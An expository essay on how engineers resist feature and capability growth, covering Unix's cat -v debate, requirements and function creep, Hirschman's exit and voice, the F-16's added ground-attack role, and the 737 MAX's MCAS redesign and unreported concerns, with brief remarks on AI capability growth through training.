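# How engineers resist feature and capability growth from inside their organisations

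## What feature growth is and how insiders can object to it

Feature growth is the addition of functions to a system beyond those its original designers intended. It happens to aircraft, weapons, programming languages and AI models. In each field, some of the people who build the systems have objected to it, with mixed results and not always with good reason.

A small example is the `cat` command in Unix, an operating system that began at Bell Labs. `cat` joins files end to end and sends the result to the output. Because the output is often a screen, people also use `cat` to read a single file. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, later added an option, `cat -v`, which shows invisible control characters in readable form. Pike and Kernighan, two Bell Labs programmers, objected in *Program design in the UNIX environment* (1984). They granted that the function was new and that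 no existing program performed it well, but they opposed putting it in `cat` because this confused the command's job, joining files, with what the command happens to do in one common case. They saw the option as part of a wider decline, in which old programs had become "encrusted with dubious features" as Unix spread.

Other Unix programmers continued the argument. Harris (1985), in *cat -v and ls -C considered harmful*, agreed that people needed the function but favoured a separate program for it, `vis`. A reply, *The Visible Cat*, defended the option as convenient, because a user who wanted both line numbers and visible control characters could run `cat -nv` instead of a chain of three programs. But the reply partly conceded the point and suggested moving the option to `pr`, a program that already formatted text. The developers of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, left the option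 out, and Melekhin (2022) quotes their reason, that it gave "too fine a degree of control over what is made visible". The option survived on Linux, where Finch (2017), in *basic tools / Universal Unix*, admitted to using it because `vis` was not available.

### Definitions

Feature growth is commonly called "feature creep", which is a disparaging term. Users disagree about which features are practical and which are clutter, so "growth" is the better word while the merits of a change are in dispute.

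Large engineering projects work from requirements, which are written statements of what the finished system must do. Requirements creep is the addition or tightening of requirements after development has begun. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes it as unplanned change in a programme's requirements. In a 2012 essay that SpaceNews republished, Wayne Hale, a former manager of NASA's space shuttle programme, compared it to a home renovation in which a family is redoing the children's bedroom and somebody asks whether the bathroom could have new wallpaper too. He also gave the example of a presidential helicopter that somebody suggests should carry a radio able to reach anybody anywhere.

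It can be hard to tell a new requirement from a detail of an old one. GAO found that high-level requirements rarely grew across 78 major weapon programmes, and attributed the problems to the thousands of lower-level technical requirements that engineers define after development begins. Such a requirement may add to the system or only spell out what the buyer had already asked for. According to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #91*, programme offices are often genuinely confused about which requirements belonged to the original plan, and their managers have strong incentives to blame all cost growth on new ones.

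Function creep is the use of an existing system for purposes other than the one people accepted it for. For example, a city might install cameras to collect road tolls, and the police might later use them to track suspects. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". The change is imperceptible because each step is small enough to escape notice. The debate that an open proposal would have provoked never happens, so people can fairly contest the change afterwards.

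An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, disputes the assumption behind this definition. It argues that the ability to take on more functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so repurposing is normal and commentators are wrong to treat it as an exception. If that is right, an engineer who waits for a visible departure from the plan before objecting has probably waited too long. The original plan still matters, though, because without it nobody could tell that the use had changed.

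Complaints about creep therefore rest on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which somebody specified, approved or announced it. A hammer is for hitting nails, as the online entry *function creep* puts it, whatever else a person might do with it. A complicated system's purpose is harder to state, because the engineers' specification, the regulator's approval and the company's announcement can each describe a different one. An objector who appeals to the original purpose has to settle which of them counts.

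### Four kinds of growth

Growth reaches a system by several routes, and an objector has more to work with on some of them than on others.

People often add functions on purpose, as Berkeley's programmers did with `cat -v` and the US Air Force did when it gave the F-16, a light fighter, more missions. Such an addition starts as a proposal with a sponsor, and a critic can argue against it before anyone builds it.

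A function can also keep its name but gain authority, meaning it can act more forcefully, in more situations or with less human supervision. For example, the final version of MCAS, a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX, could move the aircraft's horizontal tail much further than the first design allowed. Growth in authority is easy to miss because the list of functions looks the same, and reviewers who have already approved a function may see no reason to review it again.

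Sometimes people put much the same technology to a new use. Software that recognises objects in ordinary photographs can, with some adaptation, recognise them in drone footage, and Google's employees argued over this use in Project Maven, the company's work for the US military. The engineers who wrote the original software may hear of such a use late or not at all, since the people who sell and buy the system make the decision.

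Training can give an AI model capabilities that nobody specified, a kind of growth that was rare in older engineering. Programmers run a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until a language model's output scores well, and then they test the model to find out what it can do. They do not write its abilities one at a time. Capability growth means any increase in what a system can do, whether someone specified the new ability or it came from training a larger or better model.

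Jumps in capability can be large. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document of test results and risks, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company reported a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores over its previous best model (Anthropic, 2026). Such a leap is good evidence of fast capability growth, but weaker evidence that any one ability came as a surprise, because developers aim for broad improvement in fields such as coding, even if they cannot list in advance everything it will bring.

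Once a model has an ability, the company still has to decide who may use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An employee who objects to such an ability can argue about whether to train the model, which safeguards to add and whether to release it, but can't delete the ability from a specification.

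### Voice, exit and the power to refuse

The usual framework for thinking about discontented insiders comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, and gave two answers, exit and voice. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. For example, a dissatisfied customer can switch brands (exit), write to the manufacturer (voice), or do both.

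Loyalty, in this scheme, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. The possibility of exit gives managers more reason to listen. But the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

Hirschman returned to exit and voice in a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He had earlier assumed that exit generally requires no sacrifice unless a person feels loyalty, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. That fits a shopper better than an engineer, who gives up a salary and perhaps years of work on a design by resigning. Managers may also retaliate against an engineer who speaks up, and one critic may achieve little unless colleagues join in. Hirschman argued in the later article that the time and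 effort people put into voice can become a benefit to them, which may help explain why some object even when they are unlikely to succeed.

For an engineer who opposes an addition, the scheme comes down to four possible moves:

- Argue. This covers a remark in a design meeting, a memo, a petition and the use of a dissent channel, which is a formal route by which an employee can record a disagreement and have it answered.
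- Use a formal power to stop the change, if the engineer has one. Such a power is a veto, and it differs from the right to advise against something.
- Seek allies outside, for example among regulators, legislators, journalists, customers or the members of a standards committee.
- Leave, and in some cases build a rival design. This is far easier for somebody who wants a smaller programming language than for somebody who wants a smaller fighter.

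Hirschman's categories count both a memo and a veto as voice, but in engineering the difference is often decisive. Whether an engineer has a veto depends largely on configuration control, a procedure in which a named body must approve each change to an agreed design. Engineers first fix a baseline, the version from which everyone works. Anyone who wants to change it submits a written request, specialists assess the effects on cost, schedule, safety and the rest of the system, and a board accepts or rejects the change and records its decision. An objector with a vote on that board can stop a change that an equally well-informed colleague without one can only argue against. The procedure is poorly suited to capability growth through training, because nobody can list in advance everything a larger model will be able to do, though a board can still rule on the training run or the release.

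The space shuttle is an example of this control in practice. Hale recalled in SpaceNews that its managers upgraded the main engines but declined to build advanced solid rocket boosters or liquid-fuelled strap-on boosters. He thinks a good manager has to refuse even very good ideas, because every experienced manager has seen some of them overrun their budgets, cause unexpected trouble or fail.

He also described how, as money grew tighter, people began asking "is this really a requirement" to get out of doing things. His superiors eventually refused an operation he had championed because "nobody has a requirement for that". Hale says the operation bore directly on the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, though he adds that it probably would not have helped. Even so, a board that rejects additions for lack of a requirement can also reject useful ones.

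### Three questions and a gap in the record

Disputes as different as these are hard to compare, and it helps to ask the same things of each:

- Did anyone stop the addition?
- Did the objector's prediction come true?
- What did the objector pay?

The answers are independent of one another. Being right does not guarantee that an engineer wins the argument, and either outcome may damage their career. The answers also come in degrees. Linux still has `cat -v`, but the POSIX developers declined to make it standard, so its critics partly succeeded. It is hard to establish whether the option did the harm that Pike and Kernighan feared, because confusion about a program's job is difficult to measure.

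Even a clear prediction can be hard to judge afterwards. In the 1970s NASA required a way to repair the shuttle's fragile heat-shielding tiles in space, spent heavily on it, failed and deleted the requirement. When managers reinstated it after the loss of Columbia, many experts warned them against repeating the mistake. Those experts were wrong, because materials had improved over thirty years and the project succeeded, though it was very expensive and significantly affected the schedule. No crew ever needed to repair a tile in space, but Hale credits the repair kit, along with other improvements, with giving NASA the confidence to fly another 20 missions. People who thought the kit was a waste could cite this history, and so could people who thought it was indispensable.

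A more serious difficulty is that people rarely hear about the refusals that work. These disputes usually end quietly in a meeting. Nobody builds the function, nothing crashes and nobody resigns, so no investigator or journalist has a reason to write about it. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that successful weapon programmes resisted new requirements after approval. The same programmes also used mature technology, made realistic estimates and kept their funding stable, so the refusals don't fully explain their success. But each refusal presumably disappointed somebody who wanted more, and hardly any of them has been named or studied.

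Famous cases over-represent conflict and failure, and they probably make objectors look right more often than they are. An engineer whose warning preceded an accident ends up in the official report, while one who forecast disaster for a function that went on to work well has little reason to publish the forecast, and few people would read it. Other engineers have doubts but never voice them. Famous cases can show how an objection moves through an organisation and who had the power to act on it, but they are a poor guide to how often objections succeed or deserve to.

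Mistaken refusals may be the hardest to find, because the loss is something useful that nobody built. Hale's rejected operation is on the public record because a shuttle was lost and he chose to write about it nearly ten years later.

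## The F-16: a light fighter that was given more missions

The F-16 is a single-engine fighter that General Dynamics designed for the US Air Force in the early 1970s. Its first supporters wanted a cheap, agile aircraft for close combat with other fighters in daylight and clear weather. In 1975 the Air Force changed the design so that the aircraft could also attack ground targets, and several of those supporters tried to stop the change.

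They belonged to an informal group known as the Fighter Mafia. Its leader was Colonel John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot and tactician. Pierre Sprey and Thomas Christie were analysts at the Pentagon, and Harry Hillaker designed the aircraft at General Dynamics.

### How the group won its fighter

The group began by complaining about the price of the F-15, a large twin-engine fighter that the Air Force was developing. Few people questioned that it would be superb, but many doubted the country could afford it in quantity. According to McAllister's *To Fly a Falcon* (1992), a 1968 study found that ten years of expected funding would buy about 1,200 F-111s, F-4s and F-15s, or 4,200 austere fighters.

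The members agreed about cost but otherwise wanted different things. Mike Loh, an Air Force officer who worked with Boyd and later helped run the F-16 programme, described their aims in Air & Space's *The Outrageous Adolescence of the F-16*. Boyd wanted to vindicate his theory of air combat and cared about no other mission. Sprey wanted the cheapest possible day fighter for a war in Europe. Christie was more interested in an affordable aircraft to fight alongside the F-15, which may help explain why a compromise later came from his office.

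In 1970 Colonel Everest Riccioni, another member, warned the Air Force that the Navy might develop a low-cost fighter and that the Air Force might then have to buy it. The warning helped him get $149,000 for design studies. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wanted the services to fly prototypes before committing to production. In 1972 General Dynamics and Northrop won contracts to build two prototypes each. Air Force leaders were willing to let the prototypes fly but had no plans to buy either design, because they saw a light fighter as a threat to the F-15.

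Two things changed their minds. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway were looking for a new fighter and were more likely to buy one that the US Air Force also flew. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, also offered to let the Air Force keep its planned F-15s and add about four wings of 72 aircraft each, if it filled the new wings with light fighters. On 13 January 1975 the Air Force chose General Dynamics' prototype, the YF-16, and planned to buy at least 650.

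The bargain got the aircraft into production, but the Air Force then had to find useful work for it. As early as 1974, the general in charge of aircraft development had said that the service could not accept the prototypes' "barebone avionics" (electronic equipment).

### What the Air Force added

The design went to a Configuration Control Committee under General Alton Slay, a former fighter pilot. The committee decided what the production aircraft would carry. Boyd could write to Slay but could not overrule him.

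*Who Ruined the F-16?*, by the historian Michael Hankins, lists the changes. Engineers strengthened the landing gear, enlarged the fuselage, wings and tail, and added a tailhook and devices to decoy missiles. They also fitted more and stronger bomb pylons, raising the load capacity from 7,700 to 15,200 pounds. The Air Force specified a radar that could map the ground and work at night and in bad weather. The aircraft became almost 1,000 pounds heavier, and its wing area grew from 280 to 300 square feet. It accelerated and turned slightly less well than the prototype but had more range and thrust.

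The Fighter Mafia called Slay's group the "Add-On Committee" and suspected that its real job was to protect the F-15. Loh, who worked on the group from 1975 to 1978, remembered its goal as "Just say 'no.'" Both descriptions could be accurate, since a committee that accepted ground attack could still reject much other equipment. Loh was defending his own work many years later, but his account partly supports the Fighter Mafia's suspicion. He said four-star generals had ordered him to keep the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, off the F-16 because they did not want the plane to compete directly with the F-15.

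The designers had also tried to make additions physically difficult by leaving little empty space inside the aircraft. *F-16 Fighting Falcon*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts that space at about 2 cubic feet in the YF-16, against 15 in the F-15. In Code One's *F-16 Designer Harry Hillaker*, Hillaker gave figures of 4.8 cubic feet for the YF-16 and almost ten times as much for the F-15. According to FAS, a member of the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force to fill the YF-16's empty space with Styrofoam so that nobody could put "gold-plated junk" there.

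### The argument from weight

Boyd's objection to added weight rested on his energy-manoeuvrability theory. It treats a fighter's speed and height as a store of energy. A pilot spends energy in a hard turn, and the aircraft that can replace it faster has the advantage. The measure of this ability is specific excess power:

P = V(T − D)/W

Here V is speed, T is the engine's thrust, D is drag and W is weight. P is the rate at which the aircraft could climb without slowing down. It is in feet per second if speed is in feet per second and the other quantities are in pounds. When P is zero, the aircraft can hold its speed and height but gain neither. Extra weight reduces P directly, because W is on the bottom of the fraction. It also increases drag, because a heavier aircraft needs more lift, and producing lift creates drag.

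A second measure is wing loading, which is weight divided by wing area. At a given speed and height, each square foot of wing can produce only a limited amount of lift before the wing stalls, so an aircraft with a lower wing loading can turn more tightly.

Boyd wanted the wing enlarged to 320 square feet to preserve the aircraft's agility, but judged by wing loading, the 300 square foot wing had already more than made up for the extra 1,000 pounds. A briefing paper of 7 March 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Lightweight Fighters (Navy & Air Force), 1974-75 (5)*, gives the F-16A a take-off weight of 22,535 pounds, which works out at 75.1 pounds per square foot. Without the added weight, and with the old 280 square foot wing, the figure would have been 76.9.

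Whether wing loading rose or fell depends on the starting weight, though. Pentagon cost analysts used a take-off weight of about 20,700 pounds for the 280 square foot design, which gives a wing loading of 73.9 pounds per square foot. The production aircraft's was slightly higher. The test office expected empty weight to grow by only about 200 pounds between the prototypes and the next batch of aircraft. Hankins relies on a company briefing from 1977, so some of his 1,000 pounds may have been added later. Wing loading changed by less than 2.5 per cent on the first two comparisons and fell by more than that on the test office's figure. Boyd's wing would have reduced it to about 70, ignoring the weight of the wing.

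Excess power, though, falls as weight increases. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 800 feet per second with 10,000 pounds more thrust than drag (round numbers chosen for illustration). Its specific excess power is 371 feet per second at a weight of 21,535 pounds and 355 at 22,535, a loss of more than 4 per cent. If the weight rises from 20,700 pounds to 22,535, the loss is about 8 per cent. A larger wing can recover some of this loss in a hard turn by producing the same lift with less drag, but the added weight remains.

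Flight tests supported this part of the argument. Staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian organisation above the services, reported that an extra 2,000 pounds lengthened the acceleration from Mach 0.9 to Mach 1.6 by 11 per cent. The formula alone predicts 9 or 10 per cent. The Air Force's draft requirement allowed 80 seconds for that acceleration, although the prototype had done it in 66 and the programme's 1972 goal was 50.

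Boyd was right that added weight would reduce performance. His case for a 320-square-foot wing was weaker, at least on wing loading, because the Air Force had already largely dealt with that problem.

### The memos of early 1975

Boyd wrote to Slay about the wing on 23 January, 4 March and 31 March. He said that manoeuvring performance had "diminished significantly", partly through engineering necessity and partly through deliberate decisions. He was cordial to Slay, though furious in private. The Air Force rejected the larger wing because it would cost more and seemed riskier. Boyd sent his last memo almost three weeks after the programme's formal review.

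With Christie's support, his subordinate Robert Croteau wrote on 27 January to Leonard Sullivan, the head of the Pentagon's programme analysis office. They warned that a move away from air combat would "subvert the purpose" of the programme. They wanted equipment suited to intense dogfights and a small radar like the one in the F-5, a cheap export fighter.

On 4 February Croteau wrote again and called the Air Force's configuration unacceptable. He argued that ground-attack equipment would add weight and cost and make the aircraft harder to maintain, and that bombing training would take time from air combat training. He also set out two alternatives to the Air Force's plan, an austere fighter (A) and a compromise (C).

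| Equipment | A: austere | B: Air Force | C: compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar range looking up, nautical miles | 15 | 24 | 24 |
| Radar range looking down, nautical miles | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Computer for aiming bombs | No | Yes | Yes |
| High-resolution ground map | No | Yes | No |
| Provision for Sparrow missile | No | Yes | No |

Croteau preferred A but thought that C "could be acceptable to all". C kept nearly all the air-combat equipment the Air Force wanted and allowed visual bombing. Attack at night and in bad weather would wait until the first 650 aircraft were in service, around 1985, when better and cheaper equipment might be available. If that was too long to wait, he could support building the first 350 as air-combat fighters and the other 300 for several missions. The Air Force estimated that the electronics would cost $740,000 per aircraft in C and $940,000 in its own version,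 a difference of $200,000.

Chuck Myers, a test pilot who worked in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, wrote the angriest memo. He sent it on 21 February to Martin Hoffmann, the Defense Department's general counsel, and the full text is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Lightweight Fighters (Navy & Air Force), 1974-75 (4)*. Myers called the fighter's transformation a "management travesty". He wanted Schlesinger to cap the cost of the electronics at $510,000, which would leave the Air Force unable to afford most of the ground-attack equipment. He also wanted to drop the two-seat version and relax the strength and fatigue rules to allow a lighter airframe.

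The ceiling was a clever idea because managers could enforce it without arguing over each device. The strength proposal would probably have achieved less. General Dynamics estimated that the strength specification added 14 pounds of structure to the prototype, and the Air Force estimated 49.

These objections reached the Pentagon's leadership. OSD staff adopted much of the critics' case in the March briefing paper. They recommended restraining the F-16's missions, cutting at least 1,000 pounds and capping the electronics at $750,000, although that figure was also the Air Force's own target. Schlesinger and Slay were expected at the review on 11 March, as were Christie, Croteau and Myers. But McAllister writes that Schlesinger, himself an advocate of the light fighter, chose not to fight the additions. The critics held advisory posts, so they needed him to turn their advice into an order.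 He had just persuaded a reluctant Air Force to accept the aircraft, and he may have thought a quarrel over its equipment would be a poor use of his influence.

### The Air Force's answer

The Air Force replied at length to written questions from OSD. It argued mainly that the F-16 would replace the F-4, an older fighter that also attacked ground targets. Without ground-attack equipment in the F-16, only 70 per cent of the active force could perform that mission by 1983. The remaining 30 per cent would have nothing to do once it had won control of the air. With the equipment, those aircraft would be a "swing force" that could then turn to supporting troops. The Air Force expected NATO to be outnumbered on the ground, so it thought keeping enemy aircraft away would not be enough.

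It made several further arguments:

- Air forces can also win control of the air by bombing airfields, as Israel had done in 1967, and a fighter without ground-attack equipment could not take part.
- Only the ageing F-4 and F-111, about a quarter of the active force, would otherwise be able to deliver precision-guided weapons in the early 1980s.
- Pilots would train fully for one main mission and to a lower standard for a second, and an automatic bombing system would reduce the practice they needed.
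- The air-combat design could already attack targets that the pilot could see, and ground mapping would add relatively little to the cost.

Croteau replied to the 30 per cent figure that aircraft meant mainly for ground attack would outnumber those meant mainly for air combat by more than two to one through 1985. But his count included the reserves. The active force would have 960 ground-attack and 864 air-combat aircraft in 1985, and by 1987 air-combat aircraft would be in the majority, 1,104 to 720. The Air Force said that reserve units normally received 30 days' notice before mobilisation, and its studies of short, intense wars called for early air support of ground troops. If a war in Europe was likely to be short, the active force was the one to count, and the Air Force had the better argument. It planned for F-16s to make up 39 per cent of active fighters by 1986, so the problem would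 have grown.

Hankins gives the weather as another reason for adding missions. American planners were concerned about a possible Soviet attack in Europe, where skies are often cloudy, and a day fighter would have been vulnerable to aircraft that could find it in cloud or darkness. He grants that some officers may have wanted revenge on Boyd's group, but he finds that the case for several missions was logical and came from a wide range of people.

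Slay saw the two fighters as complementary. The F-15's developers had worked under the slogan "not a pound for air-to-ground", and Slay told the Senate in 1976 that the Air Force had deliberately kept significant ground-attack capability out of that aircraft's radar. The F-16 could supply that capability instead. He also argued that the qualities that made the F-16 good in a dogfight also made it good at attacking ground targets, so the Air Force had got "more than we paid for".

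### What happened afterwards

Hillaker came to disagree with his allies about some of the changes. He thought Boyd and Sprey's frustration was reasonable, but said that if they had stayed with a simple day fighter, "we would have produced only 300 F-16s". Air & Space reports that more than 4,500 were built and that 26 countries fly the aircraft.

This is good evidence that the multi-role F-16 was useful to many buyers, but the figure of 300 is a guess. Hillaker worked for the manufacturer, which benefited from a larger market. When the Air Force announced its choice in January 1975, its secretary, John McLucas, was already planning for 650 and hoping for a total market of 2,500 to 3,000. The four European countries had told him that they mainly wanted whatever the US Air Force bought. An unsigned paper in the same archive suggested letting foreign customers pay for extras such as ground mapping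 and all-weather interception. That might have kept some of those sales, but a day fighter is unlikely to have sold anything like 4,500.

The critics' prediction about cost was mostly wrong. Croteau had feared that the F-16 could become so expensive that more F-15s would be an equally good buy. OSD's figures for March 1975 put the average cost of an F-16 at $5.8 million and of an F-15 at $10.9 million. In 1992, McAllister called the F-16 the first American fighter to cost less than its predecessor. But it cost more than the group had planned, and OSD's analysts doubted that it would be as cheap to maintain as people had first hoped.

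The early evidence on training favoured the Air Force. Dean Stickell, who taught new F-16 pilots, told Air & Space that they could learn ground-attack skills in three flights, compared with months in the older F-100. At a 1981 bombing competition in Scotland, the F-16s destroyed all their targets, scored 88 simulated air-to-air kills and lost no aircraft.

The F-16's record in the 1991 Gulf War was less impressive. FAS says that the Air Force used it heavily and successfully against ground targets, but Air & Space reports that its pilots mostly dropped unguided bombs from high altitude and often missed. The few available targeting pods had gone to the F-15E, a ground-attack version of a fighter that was supposed to carry no extra weight for that role. The F-16 pilots complained about missing equipment, and the aircraft improved once it got the pods. This weakens the criticism one could make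 of the multi-role design, that the Air Force had compromised a dogfighter to get a mediocre bomber.

The group's distrust of radar-guided missiles was reasonable in 1975 but later became outdated. In 1974 Myers had prepared figures showing that 604 attempts to use the Sparrow in South-East Asia had produced only 54 kills. But in 1991, Sparrows accounted for 29 of 44 confirmed or probable air-to-air kills, none of them by F-16s. Loh had meanwhile got round his generals' order by quietly developing a lighter radar missile. In December 1992 an American F-16 used it to shoot down a MiG-25 over Iraq.

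The F-16 kept growing, as the group had expected. An early F-16A weighed 15,600 pounds empty, and the later Block 50 version weighed 19,200, 23 per cent more. FAS notes that fighters have traditionally gained about a pound a day and that the F-16 gained at half that rate. It credits the original designers' determination for the slower gain. If that is right, the group's campaign had a lasting effect on the aircraft even though the group lost the main argument.

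Boyd disagreed. He spent much of the late 1970s complaining to his followers that "goldplating" was ruining a pure fighter, and Hankins describes the F-16 changes as a breaking point for him. He turned to military doctrine, education and procurement. After its memos inside the Pentagon failed, the group took its case to the public as part of a larger campaign, the Defense Reform Movement.

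## The 737 MAX: a flight-control function given more authority

Late in the development of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, engineers gave more authority to a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Some of the people responsible for checking the aircraft did not know about the change, whereas both sides in the F-16 dispute knew what the Air Force was adding. MCAS played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

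The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and they blame both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Two senior Republicans on the committee were more lenient in their response to an earlier official timeline. According to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, they thought the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to re-examine.

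### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. Its managers believed they had no time to design a new aircraft, so they decided to put larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits low, and the engines of the previous version, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by only 17 inches. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack.

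The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. To certify an airliner, test pilots must fly a wind-up turn, which is a fast turn at a high angle of attack. The force they feel on the control column has to change smoothly during the turn. In the MAX, they felt the resistance slacken as they pulled back. Engineers considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they turned to software.

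MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Its purpose was modest. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), by independent experts who evaluated the later redesign, describes that purpose as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

The version that airlines received worked like this:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
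2. If the reading was high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, the flight-control computer moved the stabiliser to lower the nose.
3. The pilots could pull back on the column, which moves the elevators, the smaller surfaces behind the stabiliser. They could also press switches to move the stabiliser back.
4. Using the switches reset MCAS. If the reading was still high, it moved the stabiliser again.

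### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. It later found that the MAX also needed help to meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds.

A tail surface has less effect when the air flows past it slowly, so it has to move further. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in each activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The first version had also required both a high angle of attack and high g-force, the force that presses people into their seats in a tight turn. A slow approach to a stall produces no such force, so the engineers removed that requirement. After that, one faulty sensor could activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

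The FAA later set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the flight controls. In the group's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), its chairman described the change as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering what might go wrong when engineers write software for one situation and then modify it for another.

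Engineers classify a failure by its likely effect, and a more severe classification requires more protection, such as a second sensor. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical. That was easier to defend when MCAS made only small movements in rare conditions, but the redesign removed both limits. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures after the 2016 changes.

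The classification also depended on pilots reacting quickly, and there was reason to doubt this from the start. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". When Boeing gave MCAS more authority more than three years later, it therefore already knew that a slow reaction could be fatal. Six internal documents recorded the finding between 2015 and 2018, along with a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds, which federal guidance also assumes. One slow response does not prove that most pilots would fail, and no rule required Boeing to report it.

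Repeated activation made the danger worse. Suppose, for illustration, that MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots recover 1.5 degrees before it acts again. After four such cycles, the stabiliser is 4 degrees further nose-down than at the start. If each movement were 0.6 degrees and the pilots recovered the same proportion, it would be about 1 degree further nose-down. The control column moves only the elevators, so a pilot can pull it all the way back and still be unable to raise the nose. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes the international reviewers, who believed a fuller FAA assessment would probably have identified this danger.

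### What employees asked

Several Boeing employees noticed parts of the problem, including some authorised representatives, who checked the aircraft's compliance on the FAA's behalf.

In December 2015 one of them asked in an email whether the aircraft was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the system did some checking. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor.

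More questions followed a test flight in June 2016, in which MCAS repeatedly countered the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser. An adviser to the authorised representatives asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it didn't do so in either crash. A computer that uses only one sensor may be able to reject an impossible reading, but it can't check a plausible wrong reading against another sensor.

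Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety or certification issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", except that the pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

Boeing's test pilots were especially inclined to discount these concerns. They may have judged the risk by their own experience, but they knew about MCAS, and most airline pilots would not.

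The employees who asked these questions could not veto the design. They raised them in ordinary emails to colleagues, whereas NASA and the US nuclear regulator have channels for dissent. Teal could have refused the redesign, but he told the committee's staff that when he approved it he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. If so, the question raised in December 2015 had not reached him by the time he approved the redesign three months later. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, though he did not supervise any of them: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

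The authorised representatives could have gone to the FAA. The committee found that the one who raised concerns in 2016 did not, and that at least four knew about the 2012 simulator result and never reported it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey suggests that taking a colleague's doubt to the regulator was not easy, though it doesn't show that pressure silenced these particular people.

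The FAA was also badly placed to notice the change itself. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision to MCAS, but the agency's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not, Courthouse News reports. Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the function's increased power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Several FAA engineers said they first got a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

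Boeing told the committee in reply that it had repeatedly informed the FAA about MCAS by name and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the function's existence. But regulators who had heard of MCAS could still have had the earlier, weaker version in mind.

### The training target

Pilots of the 737 NG needed additional training before they could fly the MAX. The FAA grades such training from A to E. Level A can consist of reading a bulletin, Level B can be a computer course with a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted no more than 16 hours of training, none of it above Level B, which Teal called a "design objective".

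Boeing had also promised customers that the MAX would not require simulator training. A December 2011 contract required Boeing to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

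The target also had practical benefits for airlines, which save time and money when their pilots can move easily between versions of an aircraft. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were not enough simulators.

MCAS put the target at risk. In May 2013 Teal listed a consequence of adding it among his concerns about training. The same month, a group of employees considered dropping the name, because "every new buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". To avoid this, the group decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. An authorised representative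 agreed. The committee concedes that the description was technically accurate.

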